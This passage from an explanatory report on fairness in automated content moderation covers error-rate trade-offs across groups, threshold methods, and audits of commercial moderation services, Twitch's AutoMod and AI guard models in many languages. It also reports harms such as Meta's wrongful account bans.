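Keeping precision and FPR equal would leave almost two thirds of the harm undetected. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may be preferable, at least in some cases. This suits moderation well because the FPR is the probability that the filter flags a harmless post, which matters to the post's writer, while precision matters mainly to the people who review flags.

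Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that the FPR for Black defendants was nearly twice that for white defendants. The company behind the score replied that its precision was similar for both groups. Both findings could be true because the reoffending rates in the Florida data differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants according to official records.

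Base rates can differ even more in moderation data. In the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, raters marked 8% of all comments as toxic but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. At a precision of 80% and an FNR of 20%, these base rates imply FPRs of 1.7% and 7.9%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

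- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are harmful.
- Harmless texts have the same average score in both groups.
- Harmful texts have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let *u* be the average score of harmless texts and *v* that of harmful ones. Calibration means that the average score of all texts in a group equals its base rate, so (1 − *b*)*u* + *bv* = *b*, or

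*b* / (1 − *b*) = *u* / (1 − *v*).

Two groups with the same *u* and *v* must therefore have the same *b*. The only exception is *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, where the fraction is undefined and every score is correct. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Neither result justifies a gap in error rates between groups with equal base rates. Kim and colleagues used the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts in every dialect, so differences in base rates cannot explain NSFW-T's higher false positive rate for Chicano English.

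The results also don't establish how large the gap must be when base rates differ. If better ranking raised precision to 95% and lowered the FNR to 5% for both groups in the worked example, one group's FPR would fall from 2.2% to about 0.6% and the other's from 5.0% to about 1.3%. The higher rate would still be 2.25 times the lower one, but the gap would shrink from 2.8 percentage points to 0.7.

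### Equalized odds

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if neither its FPR nor its FNR differs between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this standard in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a way to meet it without retraining. The method needs only the classifier's scores, correct labels and each person's group.

It starts by plotting a curve for each group, with the share of harmful texts caught on one axis and the share of harmless texts flagged on the other. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. In the earlier example, groups X and Y have the same curve but reach each point at different thresholds, so setting group Y's threshold 0.1 higher makes both error rates equal across the groups.

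Groups X and Z have different curves, which meet only where the classifier flags everything or nothing, so the method requires making some of group X's decisions at random. To give group X the same error rates as group Z at a threshold of 0.5, the operator could ignore the classifier for 58% of group X's messages and flag about a quarter of those at random. Group X's FPR would rise from 2% to 16% and its FNR from 16% to 50%, and group Z's error rates would not improve.

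Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which equalises only one of the two rates. In their examples, it protects people who deserve a favourable decision, such as a loan. For someone who writes a harmless post, the favourable decision is no flag, so equal opportunity for writers means an equal FPR. For people who receive abuse, it would mean an equal FNR. A fixed threshold for each group can achieve either version but can leave the other rate very unequal. With a threshold of 0.6, group Z has the same FPR as group X, but the classifier misses 84% of group Z's harmful messages.

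Error rates alone also cannot show why a classifier treats groups differently. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases in which the statistical relationship between scores, groups and correct labels is identical. The score depends directly on a person's group in one case, and in the other only on a feature that predicts the outcome and is more common in one group. Telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as whether a harmless sentence's score changes when it is rewritten in another dialect.

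### Objections to group-specific thresholds

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise methods that achieve equality by making one group worse off without helping another. They call this "levelling down" and argue that it is rarely justified in practice. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in tying everyone's results to the worst-served group, because it gives the developer a reason to improve the classifier for that group. But until the developer does so, users in the better-served group get worse results than the classifier could give them.

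Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal error rates. A platform might require an FPR of at most 5% and an FNR of at most 20%. In the example, group X meets this standard at a threshold of 0.5 and group Y at 0.6. Group Z cannot meet it at any threshold, since catching 80% of its harmful messages would mean flagging about 44% of its harmless ones. The standard therefore identifies group Z as the one that needs a better classifier, without changing group X's results.

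Another difficulty is that the operator has to know which group a text belongs to. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) proved that if the data used to set the correction contains mistakes about people's groups, the correction will not widen either error gap as long as the mistakes are not too frequent and are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. The limit on frequency is generous, since the two groups' shares of wrongly assigned people can add up to as much as 100%. The other condition is stricter, because among people with the same true group and the same correct label, those assigned to the wrong group must be as likely to be flagged as the rest.

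Software that infers dialect from text would probably fail this requirement, because it relies on the same words as the moderation classifier. A tweet with many features of African American English is easier to identify as that dialect and may also get a higher toxicity score. Awasthi and colleagues give examples in which even a moderate violation widens an error gap. Their proof also assumes that the operator knows everyone's true group once the corrected classifier is in use. A platform can often detect the language of a post, but it rarely knows the writer's race or usual dialect.

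Biased labels are a more serious problem, because they distort both the base rates and the error rates that any correction depends on. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, returned to COMPAS, whose evaluations count arrests rather than crimes. They asked what the error rates would be if white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but had avoided arrest more often. For the reoffending rates to be equal, 12% of white defendants would need to have reoffended without being arrested. In most versions of this scenario, the true gaps in error rates were larger than the measured ones. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that unequal recorded base rates are weak grounds for calling a gap unavoidable.

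In moderation, annotators may make the opposite mistake and label harmless dialect as offensive. Suppose that in the group above with a measured base rate of 20%, half of the 2,000 "harmful" messages are in fact harmless. If the filter flagged 80% of these mislabeled messages, the same share as of the truly harmful ones, it made 1,200 wrong flags rather than 400. The group's true base rate is then 10%, the same as the other group's, and its true FPR is 13.3%, not 5.0%. The real gap in FPR between the groups is 11 points, and base rates explain none of it, although they appeared to explain the measured gap of 2.8 points.

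### Sending uncertain cases to people

When a classifier ranks texts poorly, an operator can let it decide only the clear cases and send the rest to people. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, September 2026) tested this with a separate threshold for each language. The tasks were sorting news articles by topic in 16 languages and tweets by sentiment in 14, so the results are only indirect evidence about moderation.

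For each article, a simple classifier gave every possible topic a probability. The researchers used labelled examples to set a cutoff that the correct topic would reach for 90% of articles. If exactly one topic reached the cutoff for a new article, the system assigned that topic. Otherwise, it sent the article to a person. This should limit wrong automatic labels to 10% of all articles. They compared a single cutoff, set using examples from all languages, with a separate cutoff for each language.

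| News articles | One cutoff | Cutoff per language |
|---|---|---|
| Correct topic reached the cutoff, all languages | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Correct topic reached the cutoff, Somali | 77.5% | about 90% |
| Automatic labels that were correct, Somali | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| Sent to people, Somali | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Sent to people, all languages | 6.6% | 10.1% |

With one cutoff, the system wrongly labelled about 19% of all Somali articles, nearly twice the intended limit, although the overall error rate looked fine. Separate cutoffs reduced the Somali rate to about 3%, but people then had to read more than four times as many Somali articles.

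Tweets needed more human review because the classifier was less accurate on them. With separate cutoffs, about 85% of tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga went to people. The shared cutoff was especially unreliable for Oromo, a language absent from the training data. With that cutoff, the system labelled 9% of Oromo tweets automatically and got only a third of those right, no better than guessing among three options. A separate cutoff sent 97% of Oromo tweets to people.

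Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, which must resemble the texts the system will handle. When they set the cutoffs on one official part of the tweet collection and tested them on another, the correct label reached the cutoff for only 80% of Moroccan Arabic tweets.

A moderation system would need separate limits on its false positive and false negative rates in each language. A single limit on the overall error rate would not be enough, because when only 5% of messages are harmful, a filter that flags nothing would meet a 10% limit. Measuring the false negative rate would require enough harmful examples in each language. The system would also need reviewers who can read those languages.

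A larger study, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that separate thresholds leave much of the inequality in place. It tested three commercial models on voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted, and a request went to a person if the model's confidence was below 0.9. Even when a model answered correctly in both English and another language, it handled the English version automatically more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average.

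Yao and colleagues then set a threshold for each language so that about 5% of automatic answers would be wrong. The models still handled a larger share of requests in English than in the other languages, by 17 to 19 percentage points on average. The thresholds also missed the 5% target in about half of the trials, which is usually a risk when an operator aims exactly at a limit. A stricter method sets a threshold only if the labelled examples give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within the limit. With 150 examples per language, it found such a threshold in at most 30% of trials for any model. With 300 examples, it found one in 63% and 55% of trials for two models but only 11% for the third.

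Translating every request into English reduced the gap at the shared threshold of 0.9 to about one point. With separate thresholds and the 5% error target, English still led by 7 to 14 points. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 similar models in English and 13 other languages. It found that accuracy was always lower in the other languages, but confidence fell only about half as much. It recommends setting a threshold for each language with a few hundred labelled examples, and choosing a model that already works well in the languages its users speak.

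## Error rates by group and language in tested systems

Researchers usually cannot inspect a commercial moderation classifier, but they can send it labelled texts and count its mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used this method to test services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective API. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, so their figures describe the services as they were then.

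### Five commercial services

The audit used four English datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. The hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, profanity or threats. People wrote the texts in SBIC, while a language model wrote much of ToxiGen.

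| Service | Civil Comments, FPR | Civil Comments, FNR | SBIC, FPR | SBIC, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

On Civil Comments, Google's service flagged more than half of the harmless comments but missed fewer than 2% of the harmful ones. Perspective API rarely flagged a harmless comment but missed about a fifth of the harmful ones. All five services missed a larger share of the harmful content in SBIC than in Civil Comments.

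A different threshold would help some services more than others. On ToxiGen, Perspective API missed 75% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have let it catch many more harmful texts while wrongly flagging some more harmless ones. Google's AUC was 0.67 on Civil Comments. On HateXplain it was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so no threshold could have made it accurate.

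Scores on Civil Comments may also overstate how well some services perform. Amazon's service and Perspective API both reached an AUC of 0.97 on it, but neither scored above 0.83 on any other dataset. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective API, published these comments with their labels, so both companies may have trained on them.

The group with the lowest AUC changed with the dataset. Hartmann and colleagues calculated each group's AUC on a mixture of texts about that group and texts from the whole dataset. OpenAI's AUC for LGBTQIA+ people was its lowest for any group on Civil Comments (0.72) but its highest on HateXplain (0.95). Amazon's results reversed in the same way, so a ranking of groups from a single dataset is weak evidence of how a service treats them in general.

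The overall rates also hid failures on particular groups. Google's false positive rate on ToxiGen was 39% overall, but Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of those texts were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Error rates can differ between groups because texts about some groups are harder to classify. To control for this, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service. Terms for Latino people often got lower scores than "white". Google's service showed little bias against the word "Muslim", even though it did poorly at ranking texts about Muslims. The researchers suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", may have affected its scores.

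Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses. The researchers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels, judging 13% of Perspective API's supposed wrong flags to be hateful and 12% of OpenAI's supposed misses to be harmless. Some of the measured errors are therefore probably mistakes in the labels.

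### Harmless text about identity groups

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) measured only how often moderation systems wrongly flagged text. The researchers tested Perspective API, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Their 567,000 texts included online comments, tweets, and film and television episode summaries. They tagged texts as about women, men, Christians, non-Christian religions, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people or disability.

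The main measure is a group's false positive rate divided by the overall false positive rate, so a value of 2 means the system wrongly flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general. On comments and tweets, OpenAI's highest ratio was 2.2, for text about non-Christian religions. The highest ratios for Llama Guard (2.3) and Claude (2.0) were for text about white people.

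On the plot summaries and a smaller set of texts from OpenAI, men had the highest ratio for both OpenAI (5.1) and Claude (3.0). OpenAI's overall FPR on these texts was only about 3%, so a ratio of 5.1 means it flagged roughly 15% of the harmless texts about men. Claude flagged 25% of them.

Violence in the plots may explain much of this. Proebsting and colleagues treated a summary as harmless if the film was rated suitable for 13-year-olds, and the wrong flags they examined were often for shootings and action scenes. Age ratings also differ from moderation policies, so a service that prohibits descriptions of violence could correctly flag such a summary under its own rules.

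A statistical model that adjusted for length, type of text and the presence of slurs gave a more consistent result for religion. All the systems were more likely to flag harmless text about non-Christian religions, or gave it higher scores. But the model did not adjust for topic, so some of the apparent effect of religion could come from heated political argument. The researchers read 50 comments and tweets that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged, of which 42 concerned politics and 17 concerned religion.

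Template sentences like those of Dixon and colleagues avoid that problem. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar templates, and the ratio was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, but it was 3.6 for LGBT terms and 1.8 for terms for straight people. The training seems to have worked for most identity terms but not for sexual orientation, and it did not prevent the mistaken flags on real comments about religion.

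Perspective API did best in this audit. Its highest ratio was about 1.6, for text about LGBT people. Proebsting and colleagues credit Jigsaw's long work on the problem. But about four fifths of the comments and tweets came from a dataset that Jigsaw had labelled, which probably gave Perspective API an advantage.

In the largest comparison, *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through Perspective API, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models. The hateful sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. The rest were positive or neutral.

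The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's service. Across all systems, hateful sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and those about race 0.79, compared with 0.58 for social class and 0.56 for education. Part of that difference may be deliberate, since hate-speech policies often protect race and sexual orientation but not education.

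These average scores are not error rates, because an error rate also depends on the score at which each system flags text. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that this threshold is about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and about 0.63 for Mistral's, so the same score can lead to different decisions. The "false positive rates" they report for positive sentences are also average scores.

The scores for the positive sentences show that the systems differ in what they classify as hate. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. For sentences that praised Black people but called them by a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, and those from OpenAI's service ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Either a high or a low score could be right, depending on whether the policy prohibits the slur itself or only its use as an attack.

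### Hate without slurs on Twitch

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool on the live-streaming site Twitch that holds back chat messages it classifies as harmful. The researchers set up private streams on Twitch and had chatbots post more than 107,000 English messages from four datasets. They turned on all the filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting.

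AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it caught only about 7%. On DynaHate, a dataset designed to fool classifiers, it flagged 41% of both the hateful and the harmless messages, so its flags did not help distinguish between them.

Shukla and colleagues tested what AutoMod was reacting to by taking 110 slur-free hateful messages that it had missed and replacing each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught every message. They also had GPT-4o write harmless educational or empowering statements using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod flagged 98.5% of these at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a more lenient one, although Twitch's guidelines permit such uses when the intent is clear.

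The 98.5% false positive rate is for statements built to contain phrases that AutoMod tends to flag, so it does not describe ordinary chat. Changing the filter setting would not have solved the problem of missed hate, because once the filters were on, making them stricter improved performance by only about 1%.

With only the matching filter turned on, AutoMod caught 19% of misogynistic messages, 17.5% of messages about sex, sexuality or gender, 12% of those about race, ethnicity or religion, and 11% of those about disability. Some messages, most of them containing slurs, disappeared before they reached AutoMod. Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch blocks certain words across the site. If so, the protection a group gets depends partly on which slurs Twitch blocks.

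### Flag rates without labels

Some audits compare how often a system flags text about different groups without establishing how much of the text is harmful. Achara and Chhabra compared four services in this way. OpenAI's service showed the largest differences between groups, especially by sexual orientation. They rated Google's service the fairest. Its results were close to those of a program that flags comments at random, which treats all groups equally. Yet Google's service had the highest false positive rate of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, on every dataset they used.

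Both results can be true. A group's flag rate depends on its base rate *b* as well as on the classifier's errors:

flag rate = FPR + *b* × (1 − FNR − FPR).

Suppose that 8% of the comments about one group and 28% of those about another are harmful, and that a classifier has the same false positive and false negative rates for both. The flag rates for the two groups would differ by 8 percentage points with Google's error rates on Civil Comments and by 15 points with Perspective API's. By this measure, Perspective API looks less fair only because it is better at telling harmful comments from harmless ones.

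Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited three guard models (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard) on 72,659 sentences from web pages. Each sentence had already been flagged by at least one of four filters that developers use to clean training data.

| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
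| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |

These figures are flag rates, and the sentences may differ in more than the group they mention, so the differences do not necessarily show over-flagging, as Stranisci and colleagues call it. One of the four filters, a list of sexual words, flagged 61% of the sentences about women and 47% of those about men, so sexual vocabulary was more common in this sample's sentences about women. A guard model that treated both groups identically could therefore still flag more sentences about women.

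In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mention Central America or its people, against 26% for other regions. A list of sexual words also flagged 99% of the Central America sentences, so Llama Guard may have reacted to sexual content rather than to the region.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those a guard model had flagged. This suggests many of the flags were unnecessary. But the sample included, by design, many cases where the filters and guard models disagreed, and the students decided whether to remove a text, not whether it violated a guard model's policy. The study does not break down their labels by group, so it cannot show whether wrong flags were more common for women than for men.

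### Eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error with HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck. Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 as a set of short English sentences, each testing a particular use of language. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is a harmless case, and "That's only natural for a queer like you" is a hateful one. Multilingual HateCheck added ten languages in 2022. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the cases in those languages. The earlier result on reclaimed slurs, where the four classifiers got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses right, came from HateCheck.

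Sabadin and colleagues used the contrast cases and the implicit hate from these collections. Contrast cases are harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to reject it. The five systems were a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters), and PolyGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of contrast cases that the system flagged, and the second is the percentage of implicit hate that it missed.

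| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
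| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

The contrast cases are deliberately hard, so PolyGuard's FPR of 60% on them doesn't mean it would flag 60% of harmless posts on a website. The test also required the guard models to find hate speech in isolated sentences, whereas their developers built them to judge requests to an AI system under a broad safety policy.

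The Hindi results show why an audit needs both the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). The word list contains Hindi words only in the Devanagari script, so it matched nothing in sentences written in Latin letters. If the audit left out missed hate, the list's FPR of zero would make Hindi look like the best-treated language. All three guard models also had their lowest FPR and highest FNR in Hindi.

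Sabadin and colleagues use the term "coupling" for a pattern in which the languages with the most wrong flags have the least missed hate. For the word list, the correlation between the two error rates across languages was −0.91. The list covers English well, so it flags many English sentences, both hateful and non-hateful, but few of its words match the Arabic sentences.

The toxicity classifier's correlation was −0.73, for a different reason. Its threshold was 0.5 in every language, but its typical score for a harmless contrast case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. This resembles the shifted scores of group Y in the earlier example. A separate threshold for each language could even out the errors, but the classifier would still be inaccurate because it ranked the sentences poorly in every language.

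The small Qwen3Guard showed no clear relationship between FPR and FNR. PolyGuard's correlation was positive (0.65) without Hindi, but with Hindi included it fell to 0.24 and was not statistically significant. Arabic had PolyGuard's highest FPR and, apart from Hindi, its highest FNR. Sabadin and colleagues present Arabic as a language with both problems, but the evidence for a high FPR is weak, because their test found that PolyGuard's FPRs differed between languages no more than expected by chance.

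The researchers wanted to separate poor ranking from a badly placed threshold, so they compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. It equals the AUC for a yes-or-no decision, so the two measures are comparable.

| | Average of the other nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
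|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, but the French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless contrast cases as hateful, so their performance was easy to match.

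The two larger guard models ranked cases much better than the small one in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard missed more implicit hate than the small one (63% against 50%) but flagged fewer harmless cases, so it mostly replaced false positives with missed hate.

Sabadin and colleagues did not test why. The sentences were clear enough for native speakers. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, so its result cannot be due to a complete lack of training data. The developers of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard relied heavily on machine translations of English safety data. These translations may contain little informal Hindi written in Latin letters, but that would not explain the result in Arabic.

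Each language had only about 20 sentence templates for implicit hate, and the cases are not translations of one another, so small differences between languages mean little. The English version of the test has been public since 2021, and developers may have trained on it. The authors' company, Tuteliq, builds moderation systems, which gives them an interest in the result. However, the test did not include Tuteliq's products, and anyone can repeat it because the cases and all five systems are public.

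### African languages

None of those eleven languages is among those with the least training data. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. A language model wrote safe and unsafe prompts about situations in particular African countries. Three native speakers labelled each prompt, and others checked and corrected the machine translations.

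Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score, averaged across safe and unsafe prompts, of 53.1% or less. Random labels would score about 50%, because the set of prompts was designed to be half safe and half unsafe. General-purpose language models did better than the specialised guard models. Models better at recognising unsafe prompts often had a larger gap between English and the African languages, which fits the finding that larger models helped some languages much more than others.

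*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guard models judge whether an AI system's side of a conversation follows a written policy. The researchers started with questions from African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts, used language models to write the policies and conversations, and translated both into ten African languages. They also tested English policies with translated conversations, so the results partly separate the models' trouble with the conversation from their trouble with the policy.

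| Guard model, F1 | Both in English | Only the conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 64% | 30% | 42% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82% | 68% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95% | 81% | 52% |

The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard lost 14 points when only the conversation was in an African language and another 29 when the policy was too. DynaGuard did better when the policy and conversation were in the same language, so it may have had trouble with the mixture. PolyGuard's score did not decline, but it was already low in English.

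Poor translations could account for some of these losses. In an automatic check, translated policies often scored much lower than translated conversations, particularly in Igbo. Abdullahi and colleagues removed the low-scoring texts, but native speakers reviewed only 20 examples in each of four languages.

Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard normally apply fixed categories of harm, so their low scores in English may partly reflect a task they were not built for. F1 also does not separate false positives from false negatives, so a developer who knows only that it fell cannot tell whether to raise or lower the threshold.

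### Which findings hold across systems

The audits' findings are most consistent about which kinds of text systems misclassify. Commercial services, Twitch's filter and open models all missed much of the hate that contains no slurs, at least in some datasets or languages. They also flagged many harmless sentences that contain a slur, quote hate or name a group. Each audit used text chosen to be difficult or to mention identity groups, so none shows how often these errors happen in ordinary traffic.

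Results are less consistent on which groups fare worst. Several audits found more wrong flags or higher scores for text about LGBT people than for other text, but with OpenAI's service, such text fared worse than any other group's on one dataset and better than any other group's on another. In Kim and colleagues' audit of image filters, the same dialect raised one filter's false positive rate and lowered another's.

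Systems can err in different directions on the same text. On the Arabic sentences, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless cases and missed 16% of the hate, while the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 29% and missed 63%. An Arabic speaker would mainly need protection from wrong flags on a site that used PolyGuard and from undetected hate on a site that used the larger Qwen3Guard.

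## What wrong flags and missed harm do to users and their trust

When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless post, the writer can lose the post, its audience or, after several flags, the whole account. A business that loses its account may also lose income. Users of an AI system may get a worse answer or none. For instance, the broad biology filter that Anthropic first put on Claude Fable 5 sent some harmless questions to a less capable model. Missed harm mostly hurts other people, who see the abuse, threats or scams that the classifier let through.

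### How small differences add up

An error rate describes a single decision, but people who post often or use a chatbot every day go through hundreds of checks. Take groups A and B from the first worked example, where the filter wrongly flags 2.0% of group A's harmless messages and 3.8% of group B's. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the probability that someone with *n* harmless posts gets at least one wrong flag is

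1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ.

Suppose the platform also suspends any account that collects three flags.

| Harmless posts | At least one wrong flag, group A | At least one wrong flag, group B | Suspended, group A | Suspended, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 86% | 8% | 30% |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% | 76% | 98% |

Group B's false positive rate is less than twice group A's, but after 50 harmless posts its members are nearly four times as likely to have lost their accounts. Letting old flags expire would reduce suspensions in both groups.

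In practice, a classifier's mistakes are rarely independent. One that reacts to a dialect or to the word "queer" will repeatedly and wrongly flag the people who write that way, but not other members of the same group. The group's average error rate then understates the risk for those people and overstates it for the rest.

Chatbots can screen both the question and the answer, so a conversation with 20 harmless questions would go through 40 checks. If each check has a 2.0% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one wrong flag in the conversation is 55%. At 3.8% per check, it is 79%.

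Misses also add up. In the same example, the filter misses 40% of the harmful messages sent to people in group A and 6% of those sent to people in group B. If each person is sent ten abusive messages, someone in group A would see four on average, and someone in group B would see fewer than one. The chance of seeing at least one is 99% in group A and 46% in group B.

### Wrongly restricted accounts at Meta

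In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that AI would do more to enforce its rules. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites a Financial Times report that by June large language models were handling about half of all review requests, work previously done by people. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

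*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson's case and several others from a New York Times investigation. Hanson and her husband used her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to run an English-teaching business from Portugal. In March, she learned that Meta had flagged the accounts for deletion. Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

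In another of the cases, Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over her accounts. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier may have been right about the content, and the mistake was to punish Rodney for it. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

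Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so these cases are little evidence of how accurate its newer AI is. They show how a wrong decision can harm users and how hard it can be to reverse, but they include no comparison between groups.

On October 17, the American protest coalition No Kings lost its Instagram account for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action to encourage early voting. Its administrators remained locked out for several hours after the account reappeared. As Wallace recounts, a Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected a software tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts and had wrongly taken the account down. Under either explanation, the system reacted to the account's behaviour, not the content of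 its posts, so an audit that tests a classifier on labelled texts would not have revealed the fault. Meta also blamed system errors for restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate that month.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court on October 10 that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also pointed out that Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

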